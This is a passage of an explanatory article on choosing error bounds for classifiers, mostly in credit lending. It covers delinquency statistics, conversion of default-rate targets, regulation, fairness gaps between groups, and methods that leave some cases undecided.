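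People who disagree about costs may still agree on a bound. Suppose one member of a lender's credit committee thinks a default is 8 times as bad as a wrongful refusal, and another thinks it is 30 times as bad. In the worked example, the first would prefer a type I error of 17% and the second would prefer 5.5%. At 10%, the cost of mistakes is only 8% to 9% above the minimum under either member's ratio, so both may accept it without settling their dispute. A compromise cost ratio of 16 would give the same threshold, so the case for the bound is mainly practical. Some people who would refuse to assign a cost to a missed cancer or a false accusation are willing to say how often it may happen.

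### Proposing and revising a bound

An institution can keep these advantages and still answer the objection if it reports what its bound implies:

1. Propose a bound and state the reason for it, such as a legal limit or the record of the old process.
2. Set the threshold with a margin for the size of the sample, and report the type II error.
3. Calculate the implied cost ratio for several plausible base rates.
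4. Ask the people responsible, and those affected, whether they accept that ratio. If they do not, change the bound and repeat the calculation.
5. Choose a date for the next review, and bring it forward if the score or the base rate changes.

Results from Jabarian and Imas show how this might work. Suppose a university screens 10,000 texts, 10% of them written by Claude Opus 4, and OriginalityAI performs as it did in their test. The table uses the observed error rates, which differ slightly from the caps, and leaves out the safety margin. The last column compares each cap with the one in the row above.

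| Cap | Human texts flagged | AI texts missed | Extra AI texts caught per extra human text flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5 | 513 | – |
| 0.5% | 50 | 230 | 6.3 |
| 1% | 94 | 137 | 2.1 |
| 5% | 428 | 8 | 0.4 |

A university that chooses the 0.5% cap from this list acts as if a false accusation were between 2.1 and 6.3 times as bad as a missed AI text. If its lecturers think 20 times is closer, they should choose 0.01% and accept that the detector misses half of the AI texts. The 0.5% cap sounds just as strict when only 1% of the texts are AI-generated, but it then implies a ratio between 0.2 and 0.6. That makes a false accusation the lesser mistake, which few universities would defend in public.

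With Pangram, loosening the cap from 0.01% to 0.5% would flag about 40 more human texts and catch only 14 more AI texts, again assuming that 10% of the texts are AI-generated. A university that switches to the better detector should therefore tighten its cap. Jabarian and Imas expect detectors and language models to keep changing. They recommend regular published audits, similar to bank stress tests, so that institutions can reset their thresholds.

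Each time the university revises the bound, it should set the final threshold on a new set of texts that nobody has looked at. The threshold then does not depend on the texts used to compare possible bounds.

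## Which bound makes sense in lending?

A lender has to choose its own error bound, whereas a border agency can look its bound up in a regulation. Fan and colleagues say that several loan companies already limit their type I error, but they name none and cite no source, so other lenders cannot find out what those limits are. Fan and colleagues suggest using the delinquency rate on US credit cards as a guide, which they put at 1.5% to 6.8% over recent decades. A lender might then keep its type I error below a target based on those numbers and its own circumstances.

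The range is accurate for people who already have a card, but a type I bound concerns applicants who would default. A lender that confuses the two can refuse several times as many good applicants as it needs to.

### What the delinquency rate measures

Fan and colleagues describe the rate as the share of cardholders who miss required payments for at least two months in a row. The official statistic counts dollars instead of people. According to the Federal Reserve's *Charge-Off and Delinquency Rates on Loans and Leases at Commercial Banks*, it is the dollar amount of delinquent loans divided by the dollar amount of all loans outstanding. A loan becomes delinquent at 30 days past due, as FRED's *Asset Quality Measures, Delinquencies on All Loans and Leases, To Consumers* explains. (FRED is the public database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis.)

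FRED's series *Delinquency Rate on Credit Card Loans, All Commercial Banks* starts in 1991. The rate peaked at 6.77% in the second quarter of 2009, after the financial crisis, and reached its low of 1.53% in the third quarter of 2021. It was 2.92% in the first quarter of 2026, according to FRED, and 2.85% in the second, according to Richter (2026) in *Credit Card Delinquencies, Payment Volume, Balances, Debt-to-Income, Credit Limits in Q2 2026*.

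The late-payment rate also depends on whether it is measured by accounts or by balances. FRED's *Large Bank Consumer Credit Card Balances* gives both measures for the same large banks. In the third quarter of 2025, 1.71% of accounts were at least 30 days late, but those accounts held 3.29% of the balances, so the average late account owed nearly twice as much as the average account. Error rates count applicants, so the share of accounts is the closer match.

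The type of lender matters even more. In the third quarter of 2024, the credit card delinquency rate was 7.48% at banks outside the 100 largest, according to FRED's *Delinquency Rate on Credit Card Loans, Banks Not Among the 100 Largest*, compared with 3.20% at all banks. The smaller banks' rate is above the range that Fan and colleagues give.

How old debts are counted also matters. Fox Business' *New York Fed finds credit card and auto loan delinquencies remain elevated* reports that 12.8% of card balances were more than 90 days late in the first quarter of 2026. This figure includes debts that banks have already written off. Richter explains that it rose because lenders now keep such debts on credit reports for longer, and cites New York Fed economists who found no fundamental worsening in how often borrowers fall behind.

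A delinquency rate also covers only the loans that are late on a given date. A loan drops out of it when the borrower catches up or the bank writes off the debt. In the last quarter of 2025, banks wrote off card loans at an annual rate of 4.11%, according to FRED's *Charge-Off Rate on Credit Card Loans, All Commercial Banks*, while 2.94% of balances were delinquent at the end of the quarter. The share of borrowers who ever default can therefore be higher or lower than the share who are late today.

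### The same percentage in two places

Even a perfect measure of defaults among existing borrowers would be the wrong number to use as a bound. In the worked example, 10% of applicants would default. The table applies four percentages to this example, each first as a bound on the type I error and then as a target for the default rate among approved loans.

| Percentage | Used as a type I bound: repayers refused | Used as a default-rate target: type I error | Used as a default-rate target: repayers refused |
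|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 6.1% | 32% |
| 1.5% | 57% | 11% | 23% |
| 2.85% | 46% | 24% | 9.9% |
| 6.8% | 31% | 65% | 0.8% |

A lender that wants at most 1% of its borrowers to default can approve 6.1% of would-be defaulters. If it instead sets the bound at 1%, approving at most 1% of would-be defaulters, it refuses almost twice as many repayers, and its default rate falls to 0.3%, far below its target. Confusing the bound with the default rate is a worse mistake at 2.85%. A default-rate target of 2.85% leads to almost the same threshold as a cost ratio of 5, but a bound of 2.85% makes the lender refuse nearly half of the people who would repay.

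A lender that reset its bound each year to match the delinquency rate would have allowed a type I error of 6.8% in 2009, when many borrowers were in trouble, and only 1.5% in 2021. Richter attributes the low rates of the pandemic years to government money and to limits on travel and other spending. Neither has much to do with how many would-be defaulters a lender should approve. The delinquency rate also depends on whom banks approved in earlier years, so a lender that copies it is partly copying other banks' past policies.

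### From a portfolio target to a bound

Delinquency figures are more useful as a starting point for a target default rate, which the lender can then convert into a bound. Let d be the target, π the base rate and e₂ the type II error. Rearranging the formula for the default rate among approved loans gives

α = [d / (1 − d)] × [(1 − π) / π] × (1 − e₂)

With a target of 1% and a base rate of 10%, the first two factors multiply to 1/11, so the lender may approve would-be defaulters at one-eleventh of the rate at which it approves repayers. The type II error depends on the threshold, so the lender has to try different thresholds until the two sides match. In the example, they match at a threshold of about 1.54, where the lender approves 68% of repayers and 6.1% of would-be defaulters.

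A lender with real data can do the conversion in six steps:

1. Choose one definition of default, such as 90 days late within two years, and use it for both the target and the data.
2. Estimate the base rate among everyone who applies, including people the lender would have refused in the past.
3. Estimate both error rates at each possible threshold and calculate the default rate among the loans it would approve.
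4. Find the lowest threshold that meets the target, and take its type I error as the bound.
5. Repeat the calculation with the base rate of a bad year, and decide which result to use.
6. Set the final threshold with the umbrella algorithm on defaulters not used in the earlier steps, and calculate the implied cost ratio.

The second step greatly affects the answer. The next table shows the bound that corresponds to a 1% default rate if the share of would-be defaulters changes and the scores within each group stay the same.

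| Base rate | Bound on type I error | Repayers refused |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 16% | 16% |
| 10% | 6.1% | 32% |
| 20% | 1.9% | 53% |
| 30% | 0.8% | 66% |

A lender that estimates the base rate from its existing customers alone will usually underestimate it, because it has already refused many of the riskiest applicants. Its bound will then be too loose. If it calculates a bound of 6.1% for a base rate of 10%, but the actual rate is 20%, 2.2% of its borrowers will default.

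The safety margin in the last step can make the lender refuse many more repayers. With 100 held-out defaulters, a bound of 6.1% and a violation rate of 5%, only one of those defaulters may pass. The typical type I error is then about 1.7%, and the lender refuses 55% of repayers instead of 32%. A lender with so few past defaults may prefer a looser bound or a higher violation rate.

A lender can check whether a target default rate is sensible by comparing the cost ratio it implies with the ratio the lender's accounts support. A 1% default rate implies a ratio of about 27, and the riskiest applicant the lender accepts has a 3.6% chance of default. If the accounts support a ratio of only 5, mistakes under this policy cost 322 per 1,000 applicants, compared with a minimum of 208. At that ratio, the cheapest policy has a default rate of 2.9%. A manager who proposes 1% because it sounds prudent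 is asking the lender to give up a good deal of profit, and should have a better reason, such as a shortage of capital.

### Rules that already limit default rates

US law limits the default rate of former students at colleges that take part in federal loan programmes. Hegji and Bryan (2023), in *Cohort Default Rates and HEA Title IV Eligibility*, describe this cohort default rate as the main federal tool for holding colleges accountable for loan repayment. The rate is the share of borrowers who start repaying in one fiscal year and default before the end of the second fiscal year after that (Federal Student Aid, *Official Cohort Default Rates for Schools*).

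Colleges face three levels of sanction. A college whose rate reaches 30% in one year has to write a default prevention plan. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Consequences of cohort default rates on your ability to participate* sets out the other two, with some exceptions. A college loses access to federal student loans if its latest rate is above 40%. It loses access to both those loans and Pell Grants, the main federal grants for low-income students, if its three latest rates are each 30% or more.

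Neither limit bounds the type I error. A lender in the worked example could approve everyone, with a default rate of 10%, and still stay far below both limits.

Requiring three bad years protects a college from bad luck. Suppose a small college has 30 borrowers a year and a true default rate of 25%. Its recorded default rate has about a 33% chance of reaching 30% in any one year, but only a 3.5% chance of reaching it three years in a row, if the years are independent. The rule also misses some colleges with a true rate above 30%, which is the kind of mistake the umbrella algorithm's margin guards against.

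Outside events can make such a limit meaningless. The national default rate was 11.8% for borrowers who entered repayment in fiscal 2012 and 7.3% for those who did so in fiscal 2018, according to *National Student Loan Cohort Default Rate*. It was 0.0% for 2020 and 2021 because the government had paused loan payments during the pandemic, so borrowers could not default, however poorly their college had prepared them. Ferguson of NASFAA, the financial aid administrators' association, reports that the fiscal 2022 rates still reflected the pause and expects the measure to remain a poor guide to borrowers' finances for several years.

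Meanwhile, many borrowers have stopped paying. The Department of Education now publishes a nonpayment rate, the share of a college's recent borrowers who are more than 90 days late. In May 2026, it was 25% or more at about 2,000 institutions, some 200 more than in the previous release (Federal Student Aid, 2026). A borrower who is 90 days late may still avoid default, so these colleges will not necessarily lose their funding, but the nonpayment rate is a better warning than a default rate of zero. The official default rates for fiscal 2023 were due in September 2026, the law firm Thompson Coburn (2026) noted in February.

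The Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages against default, uses a relative limit. Its regulations allow it to end a lender's authority to originate insured loans in an area if the lender's rate of early defaults and insurance claims is more than twice the normal rate there and above the national rate. A relative limit adjusts to a recession, since the normal rate rises too. It does less to restrain lenders if they all loosen their standards at once.

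The comparison can also penalise a lender for having riskier applicants. Suppose two lenders use the same score and the threshold t = 1, so both have a type I error of 15.9%. If 10% of the first lender's applicants would default and 20% of the second's, the default rates among their approved loans are 2.1% and 4.5%. If 2.1% is normal for the area, the second lender is over the limit although it screens just as well. It could get back under the limit by approving fewer applicants or by attracting safer ones. A bound on the type I error would treat the two lenders alike, but the FHA can observe only the defaults among insured loans.

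### How much loss can the lender bear?

For most lenders, the more important limits come from their own finances. A bank's board usually approves a statement of risk appetite, or how much risk the bank is willing to take. For consumer loans, the statement may include a ceiling on annual losses. The bank can divide this ceiling by the share of a loan it loses in a default to get a target default rate.

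Suppose the board accepts losses of 1.2% of the amount lent, and the bank loses 60% of the loan when a borrower defaults. If all loans are the same size, the target default rate is 2%. In the worked example, that allows a type I error of 15%, and the lender refuses 16% of repayers.

This works in a normal year. If a recession raises the base rate to 20% after the bank has made its loans, 4.4% of its borrowers default and it loses 2.6% of the amount lent. The bank can raise its threshold for new applicants, but not for people who already have the money. To keep losses at 1.2% in that recession, it would have needed a bound of 5.3% from the start, and would have refused 35% of repayers. How bad a year the board chooses to prepare for therefore matters as much as its ceiling on losses.

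Capital requirements set an outer limit. Capital is money from shareholders and retained profits that the bank does not have to repay, so it can absorb losses. Under the international Basel standards, a bank needs capital of at least 8% of its assets, weighted for risk, plus buffers.

A bank with $100 million of consumer loans that count in full, $10 million of capital and $3 million of annual earnings before loan losses can lose about $5.4 million in a year before its capital falls below the 8% minimum. At a loss of 60% per default, that corresponds to a default rate of 9.1%. In the recession with a base rate of 20%, the bank would stay above the minimum with a type I error as high as 38%. The minimum is much looser than the board's ceiling, which would be 5.3% in the same year. A bank that close to the minimum would also have used up part of its buffers, which restricts the dividends it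 can pay.

Capital rules can also act like a price. Some banks are allowed to calculate their capital requirements from their own estimates of default risk, and they must hold more capital against loans to riskier borrowers. Shareholders expect a return on that capital, so a careful lender includes that return in the cost of the loan and becomes stricter without anyone setting a bound. The lender still needs a limit on total losses, because a loan that is profitable on average can contribute to a loss large enough to close the bank.

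### Does the law set an error rate?

The main US and EU rules on credit scoring do not set a maximum error rate. They require lenders or developers to test their models but let them decide how well the models must perform.

In the EU, the AI Act classifies systems that assess the creditworthiness of individuals as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Developers of high-risk systems must achieve an "appropriate" level of accuracy and state that level, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. They must also test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined beforehand. A bound on the type I error would fit this requirement well, but the Act doesn't prescribe one. If a developer reported only the AUC, lenders wouldn't know the error rates at their own thresholds. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European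 Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as credit scoring.

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in lending. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can use an applicant's age as a predictive factor only if its credit scoring system passes a statistical test. The lender must base the system on data about creditworthy and non-creditworthy applicants from a reasonably recent period, validate it with accepted statistical methods and revalidate it from time to time. The regulation mentions reducing bad-debt losses as a legitimate purpose, and the lender uses its business judgment to decide how much loss is acceptable.

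Regulation B also requires a lender to give refused applicants specific reasons, either in the refusal notice or on request. Saying that an applicant failed to reach the qualifying score is not enough, so even a lender with a carefully justified bound has to explain which parts of the application lowered the score.

Bank supervisors take a similar approach. In April 2026, three federal agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk, the risk of losses from decisions based on a model's output. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* recommends comparing a model's output with actual outcomes. If errors persist outside the performance thresholds the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust, recalibrate or rebuild the model. The guidance gives no figures for these thresholds.

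The guidance is also not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, although they can act against unlawful or unsafe practices that result from poor management of models. The agencies expect it to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers conventional statistical scoring models but not generative AI or AI agents.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same change in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026). It also withdrew its 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring. The agencies plan to request public comment on model risk management, including banks' use of AI, so more detailed expectations may follow.

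A bank could adopt its bound as one of the performance thresholds in the guidance, but ordinary monitoring covers only approved loans, so it would not show whether the bank is meeting that bound. If the default rate rises from 2.1% to 4.5%, the model may have become worse at recognising would-be defaulters, or more of them may have applied. In the first case, it makes sense to rebuild the model. In the second, the type I error may not have changed, and the bank has to decide whether its old bound still keeps losses to an amount it can afford.

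## Who bears the cost of a strict bound?

When a lender tightens its bound, it avoids some defaults but refuses more people who would have repaid. Fan and colleagues measured both effects on 30,000 credit card clients in Taiwan, 6,636 of whom defaulted. Over 1,000 random splits, they trained a random forest on a third of the clients and tested it on the rest. They did this both in the ordinary way and with the umbrella algorithm, which they set to a 10% bound and a permitted violation rate of 10%.

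The ordinary classifier approved 63.3% of defaulters and refused 5.8% of repayers. The classifier with the bound approved 8.8% of defaulters and refused 70.1% of repayers. If the clients were applicants, the results per 1,000 would be as follows.

| | Ordinary classifier | 10% bound |
|---|---|---|
| Defaulters approved | 140 | 19 |
| Repayers refused | 45 | 546 |
| All applicants approved | 874 | 252 |
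| Default rate among approved loans | 16% | 7.7% |

The bound prevents about 121 defaults and makes the lender refuse about 501 more repayers, or roughly 4.2 for each default prevented. If these two classifiers are the only options, the bound raises profit only if a default costs more than about 4.2 times the profit on a good loan. If a default costs more than about 12 times that profit, the profit on the 233 good loans made under the bound no longer covers the losses on the 19 bad ones, and the lender should stop lending.

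These people already had credit cards, however, and the model used six months of their payment records, which a lender does not have for a new applicant. "Default" also meant a missed payment in the following month, which may cost a bank far less than a loan it has to write off. A bank could use such a model to decide whose credit limit to cut, but the figures are only a rough guide to what would happen with new applicants.

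Fan and colleagues think a mature bank worried about risk would not mind losing this much business, and that the loss would matter more to a startup. That may be true of the bank's finances, but the bank's size doesn't help the 501 people it refuses.

### The gap between men and women

The bound can also affect some groups more than others. Fan and colleagues compared the shares of male and female repayers who were refused. With the ordinary classifier, the gap averaged 1.7 percentage points and never exceeded 5. With the bound, it averaged 5.0 points and exceeded 5 in 45.6% of runs.

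They attribute the small gap under the ordinary classifier to the limited extent of gender bias in modern Taiwan. A simpler explanation is that the classifier refuses few repayers of either sex. If a lender refuses only 5.8% of repayers overall, a gap of 5 points would require it to refuse roughly 4% of the women and 9% of the men who would repay. A stricter threshold refuses more repayers, so small differences between the groups' scores can produce a wider gap without any change in the scores.

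### Limiting the gap as well

Fan and colleagues therefore bound both the type I error and this gap, which they limit to ε. The limit on the gap, a relaxed form of equal opportunity, requires lenders to refuse qualified people in different groups at nearly the same rate. The best rule under both limits has a separate threshold for each group.

A lender can always meet both limits by refusing everybody, but it can also meet them while using its whole type I bound. Suppose that one threshold for everybody gives a type I error of exactly 10%, but the lender refuses repayers more often in group B than in group A, and the gap is larger than ε. It can lower B's threshold, which also admits more of B's defaulters, and raise A's until the overall type I error is back at 10%. Each adjustment lowers the refusal rate for repayers in B and raises it in A. If the lender continued until it refused everyone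 in A, the gap would close or reverse. With continuous scores, the gap must therefore equal ε at some point.

Fan and colleagues illustrate this with two groups of equal size, each half defaulters and half repayers. In group A, defaulters' scores follow N(0,1) and repayers' scores follow N(4,1). Group B has the same averages but a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, so its scores are much less useful for telling defaulters from repayers.

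| Rule | Threshold for A | Threshold for B | Type I error | A's repayers refused | B's repayers refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest mistakes | 2.00 | 2.00 | 13.8% | 2.3% | 25% |
| 10% bound, one threshold | 2.56 | 2.56 | 10% | 7.5% | 32% |
| 10% bound, best thresholds | 2.08 | 2.73 | 10% | 2.8% | 34% |
| 10% bound and 10-point gap | 3.20 | 2.53 | 10% | 21% | 31% |

(Fan and colleagues present the single threshold of 2.56 as the best rule under the bound alone. Their general formula gives the two thresholds in the third row, which refuse 18.2% of all repayers instead of 19.5%.)

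In the last row, the groups are closer mainly because the lender treats A worse. It refuses nearly three times as many of A's repayers as it does under the single threshold, while the refusal rate in B falls by less than one point. Few of A's defaulters would have passed the single threshold, so raising A's threshold lets the lender lower B's only slightly without exceeding the bound.

A real lender has to set the two thresholds from past cases. The first version of the method has four steps:

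1. Split the defaulters and repayers of each sex at random into halves, and train one model on the first halves.
2. Run the umbrella algorithm separately on the held-out defaulters of each sex, which gives a minimum threshold for men and another for women.
3. Use the scores of held-out repayers to list pairs of thresholds above these minimums, and estimate for each pair the probability that the true gap exceeds ε.
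4. Among the pairs for which this probability is acceptably low, choose the one that refuses the fewest held-out repayers.

The second version is less cautious and bounds only the overall type I error. It starts from one threshold based on all held-out defaulters. If the gap is too likely to exceed ε, it lets one more defaulter of one sex pass and one fewer of the other, keeping the total the same, and repeats this until the probability is low enough. The guarantee on the type I error is then only approximate, while in the first version it can be exact. In both versions, the guarantee on the gap is approximate and improves with more data.

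Fan and colleagues tried both on the Taiwanese data, limiting the gap to 5 points and allowing a violation rate of 10%.

| Method | Type I error | Type II error | Average gap (points) | Runs with type I error above 10% | Runs with gap above 5 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary classifier | 63.3% | 5.8% | 1.7 | 100% | 0% |
| Bound alone | 8.8% | 70.1% | 5.0 | 11.6% | 45.6% |
| Both limits, type I bound for each sex | 8.1% | 71.9% | 2.2 | 3.9% | 2.7% |
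| Both limits, overall type I bound | 8.8% | 70.1% | 2.5 | 11.7% | 4.7% |

The second version halved the average gap without changing either average error rate. Two methods exceeded the type I error bound slightly more often than the permitted 10%, perhaps because Fan and colleagues measured the errors on a limited test sample.

In the last two rows, tightening the bound further refuses more repayers per defaulter kept out than the average of 4.2. Per 1,000 clients, the stricter version keeps out about 1.5 more defaulters and refuses 14 more repayers, or about nine for each defaulter. This estimate is rough because the differences are small. If a default costs a lender five times the profit on a good loan, the lender would therefore prefer the 10% bound to the ordinary classifier, but would probably do better still with a looser bound.

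### Are separate thresholds lawful?

A lender using either version has to know each applicant's sex and apply different thresholds to men and women. This is very probably unlawful in the United States. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's Regulation B (*12 CFR Part 1002*) prohibits discrimination against applicants in any aspect of a credit transaction, including standards of creditworthiness. A man refused with a score that would have been enough for a woman has an obvious complaint, even if the lender only meant to narrow a gap.

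Special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to groups that have had poor access to it, used to allow some such distinctions. In April 2026, the CFPB barred lenders from using race, colour, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies for these programmes. The ban applies to for-profit lenders, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026).

The same rule removed the "effects test" from Regulation B. Under that test, a lender could be liable, whatever its intentions, for a neutral policy that harmed a protected group without good reason. The CFPB now holds that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise such claims. The rule's effective date was July 21, 2026 (US Government Accountability Office, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026).

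Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* cautions that courts may not accept the CFPB's reading. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* objects that the rule practically eliminates for-profit programmes for underserved groups and severely weakens the CFPB's own fair-lending enforcement.

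If the rule stands, lenders have less legal reason to measure the gap and cannot close it in the most direct way. They can still collect better information about applicants whom the score separates poorly. They could also compare several scores that ignore sex and pick one with a small gap, although choosing a score for its effect on each sex may also raise legal questions.

### Should refusal rates be equal at all?

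Some researchers think equal error rates are the wrong goal, whatever the law requires. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that a lender should usually estimate each applicant's risk as accurately as it can and apply the same risk cut-off to everyone. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) expanded the argument under the same title. They want decision-makers to weigh a policy's consequences instead of requiring equal error rates.

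Suppose 10% of one group and 30% of another would default, and the scores of defaulters and repayers follow the worked example's curves in both groups. A lender with a cost ratio of 5 approves anyone whose risk of default is below 1/6. It applies the same cutoff to both groups but refuses 9.8% of the repayers in the first and 27% in the second.

The lender could refuse the same share of repayers in each group, 15.9%, by setting the score threshold at 1 for both. But the riskiest applicant it accepted would then have a 10% chance of default in the first group and a 30% chance in the second. So it would refuse someone from the first group with a 15% risk and lend to someone from the second with a 25% risk.

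Economists call this the problem of inframarginality. An error rate averages over everyone in a group, including people far from the cut-off, but only the cases near the cut-off reveal the standard a lender applies. If the distribution of risk differs between groups, applying the same standard to each generally produces different error rates.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues show this with diabetes screening, using survey data on about 15,000 US adults. If doctors screen everyone with at least a 1.5% risk, they screen 79% of Asian Americans without diabetes and 67% of White Americans without it. To screen 75% of each group overall, doctors could use a cut-off of 2.2% for Asian patients and 1% for White patients. They would then miss some higher-risk Asian patients and test some White patients who have little to gain, which harms members of both groups.

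Corbett-Davies and colleagues also prove that, for almost every combination of risk distributions, the policy with the best consequences has unequal false positive rates. They say their criticism applies in spirit to approximate equality too, but the theorem itself covers only exact equality. A tolerance of 5 points can be easy to meet, and the ordinary classifier met it in every run on the Taiwan data.

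The case for a single cut-off is also weaker in lending than the diabetes example suggests. A doctor and a patient both want the test if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks, so the same cut-off is best for both. A lender's most profitable cut-off ignores the harm a refusal does to the applicant. A strict type I bound may not maximise profit either, so moving away from it to narrow a gap does not necessarily make anyone worse off overall.

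Corbett-Davies and colleagues simulated a college with a million applicants and places for a quarter of them. The members of its admissions committee disagreed about how to balance academic preparation against diversity. For every policy that met any of the five formal definitions of fairness they tested, some other policy admitted a class that was both better prepared and more diverse. All five definitions depend on what would have happened if the decision or the applicant's group had been different, so the result does not apply directly to a limit on the gap in refusal rates. But the example with groups A and B raises a similar worry, because the lender there meets the limit mostly by refusing more good applicants from A.

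Fan and colleagues reply that weighing all the consequences is difficult in practice. Social preferences are hard to measure, and using a poor proxy for them can make an algorithm's decisions worse. They would rather have a regulator limit the gap and let the lender pursue its own goals within that limit. No one then has to put a value on every outcome, but someone still has to choose ε, and the lender can still meet the limit by treating the better-off group worse.

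The two sides are closer than they may seem. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that different lending standards for different groups might improve the distribution of wealth in the long run. They would justify such standards by that result, and don't consider equal error rates a justification in themselves.

They also warn that a single cut-off is only as fair as the risk estimates behind it. A bank that judges applicants by neighbourhood alone may estimate the average risk in each neighbourhood correctly and still turn away creditworthy people in the riskier ones. A gap in refusal rates can signal this problem, but it could also come from real differences in risk, so it is more useful as a warning than as a target. A lender that finds a large gap should look for better information about the people it refuses before it changes anyone's cut-off.

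### Leaving some cases undecided

A lender can also refuse fewer repayers by postponing some decisions. In Rava and Gang's method, the lender approves applicants above an upper threshold, refuses those below a lower one, and leaves the rest undecided. The aim is to leave as few people undecided as possible while limiting both error rates among those who get a decision. If both limits are 10%, the lender may approve at most 10% of the would-be defaulters who get a decision and refuse at most 10% of the would-be repayers who get one.

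In the worked example, a lender that bounds only the type I error, at 10%, refuses 24% of repayers. To keep both errors at 10%, the lender approves applicants who score above 1.40, refuses those who score below 0.60, and leaves 19.4% undecided.

With past cases instead of known distributions, the method has four steps:

1. Train a score on one set of cases, and use it to score a separate calibration set.
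2. For every pair of thresholds, count the correct decisions and the errors among actual defaulters, and do the same among actual repayers.
3. Test whether both error rates are convincingly below their limits.
4. Among the pairs that pass, take the highest lower threshold and the lowest upper threshold. (If they overlap, use a single threshold and decide every case.)

The combined rule in step 4 also passes the tests, and it decides at least as many cases as any single pair that passed. The test uses the statistic

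B = (1/α) × ∫₀^α (r/α)^e × [(1 − r)/(1 − α)]^k dr

where α is the limit for that class, e is the number of errors and k the number of correct decisions. The integral compares each possible error rate r below the limit with the limit itself, and averages over them. Each correct decision raises B and each error lowers it, and a pair passes if B exceeds a critical value for both classes.

Trying many pairs normally requires a stricter test. Rava and Gang avoid this by comparing all pairs with the same random sequence, in which each case is an error with probability α. They prove that if any pair with too high an error rate passes, the sequence must cross the critical value at some point. They can calculate the probability of this exactly, so one critical value per class is enough for the whole search. With a 95% guarantee for both limits together and equal allowances for each class, a 10% limit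 requires at least 35 calibration cases in each class.

The guarantee leaves more people undecided. Rava and Gang ran a simulation with two bell curves as far apart as those in the worked example and 500 calibration cases per class. The method left 42.2% of cases undecided, compared with 19.4% when the distributions were known. Across the distances they tried, it exceeded a limit in at most 0.5% of runs, below the permitted 5%, so it is stricter than necessary.

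They also tested the method on two real datasets, splitting each at random 1,000 times. One was the Taiwanese credit card data. The other covered 6,172 people in Broward County, Florida, with scores from COMPAS, a tool that estimates the risk of reoffending. The table shows the average share of cases left undecided.

| Limit on both errors | COMPAS | Taiwanese credit cards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | – | 99.9% |
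| 15% | – | 87.6% |
| 20% | 95.8% | 58.7% |
| 25% | 64.0% | 36.8% |
| 30% | 35.5% | 13.5% |

The errors mostly stayed within the limits. On the COMPAS data with a 25% limit, both error rates were below 24.7% in 95% of the splits. With a 20% limit, the method made no decisions in 570 of the 1,000 splits.

The credit results put the 70.1% refusal rate in Fan and colleagues' study in context. Rava and Gang used a model that combined a random forest with boosted trees. It could not keep both error rates at 10% without leaving almost everyone undecided, because the scores of defaulters and repayers overlap too much. More calibration cases would not reduce the overlap.

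They also compared their method with two versions of Learn then Test. On the COMPAS data with a 25% limit, these left 74.2% and 79.0% of cases undecided. On the credit data, the version that tests pairs in a fixed order and stops at the first failure decided no cases, because the first pair always failed.

### Who waits?

The people left undecided are those with middling scores. In the worked example, they number 194 per 1,000 applicants, and about 175 of them would repay. Waiting helps them only if someone looks at information the score does not include, such as recent pay slips. A short-staffed lender may let their applications lapse. In effect, it then refuses 27.5% of all repayers, although its error rate among decided cases still appears to be 10%.

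Delay can also do harm. A house buyer may lose the house, and someone who needs money for an urgent repair may turn to a more expensive lender. In criminal justice, leaving a case undecided may not be neutral, because a person waiting for a judge to decide on pretrial release is either in jail or free in the meantime.

Some groups may also wait longer than others. If the lender uses the same two thresholds for groups A and B from the earlier example and limits each overall error rate to 10%, the thresholds are about 1.08 and 2.93. The lender then leaves 14% of A and 20% of B undecided. Among the repayers whose applications it decides, it refuses 0.2% in A and 20% in B, so the error rate in B is twice the overall limit.

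Separate limits for each group would correct this, but the lender would have to leave about 65% of cases in B undecided, while it could decide every case in A. The lender would also need different thresholds for the two groups, which raises the legal problem again.

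## Do both methods hold up on real loan data?

A lender chooses its threshold using past loans and then applies it to new applicants, who may differ. In the worked example, a 10% bound keeps the threshold at 1.28 whatever share of applicants would default. If that share rises from 10% to 20% and the score distribution within each class stays the same, the lender approves 20 would-be defaulters per 1,000 applicants instead of 10.

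A lender that instead keeps the equivalent cost ratio, 15.8, and updates its default probabilities raises the threshold to 1.69.

| | Before the change | After, 10% bound | After, cost ratio of 15.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type I error | 10% | 10% | 4.6% |
| Defaulters approved | 10 | 20 | 9 |
| Repayers refused | 213 | 189 | 302 |
| Default rate among approved loans | 1.4% | 3.2% | 1.8% |

If a default is still as bad as 15.8 wrongful refusals, the lender should tighten, and keeping the bound makes its mistakes cost 13% more than necessary. A bank short of capital would probably want to tighten too, as would a supervisor worried about bank failures. A supervisor worried about the supply of credit might prefer the bound, because if every lender tightens in a downturn, many people who would repay have nowhere to borrow.

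The cost-weighted rule tightens only if the lender updates the probabilities. A model fitted to the old data gives an applicant with a score of 1.28 a 6% risk of default, when the true risk is now 12.5%. A lender relying on that model would approve the same 20 defaulters as under the bound, believing it was applying a cost ratio of 15.8 when the real ratio was 7.

The correction multiplies each applicant's odds of default by 2.25, the ratio of the new odds in the population (1 to 4) to the old (1 to 9). The lender can estimate the new base rate before any loan goes bad, because the average score of all applicants falls from 1.8 to 1.6. With 1,000 applications, the sampling error in this average is only about 0.04. The estimate is valid only if the scores within each class have not changed.

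### Outcomes the lender never sees

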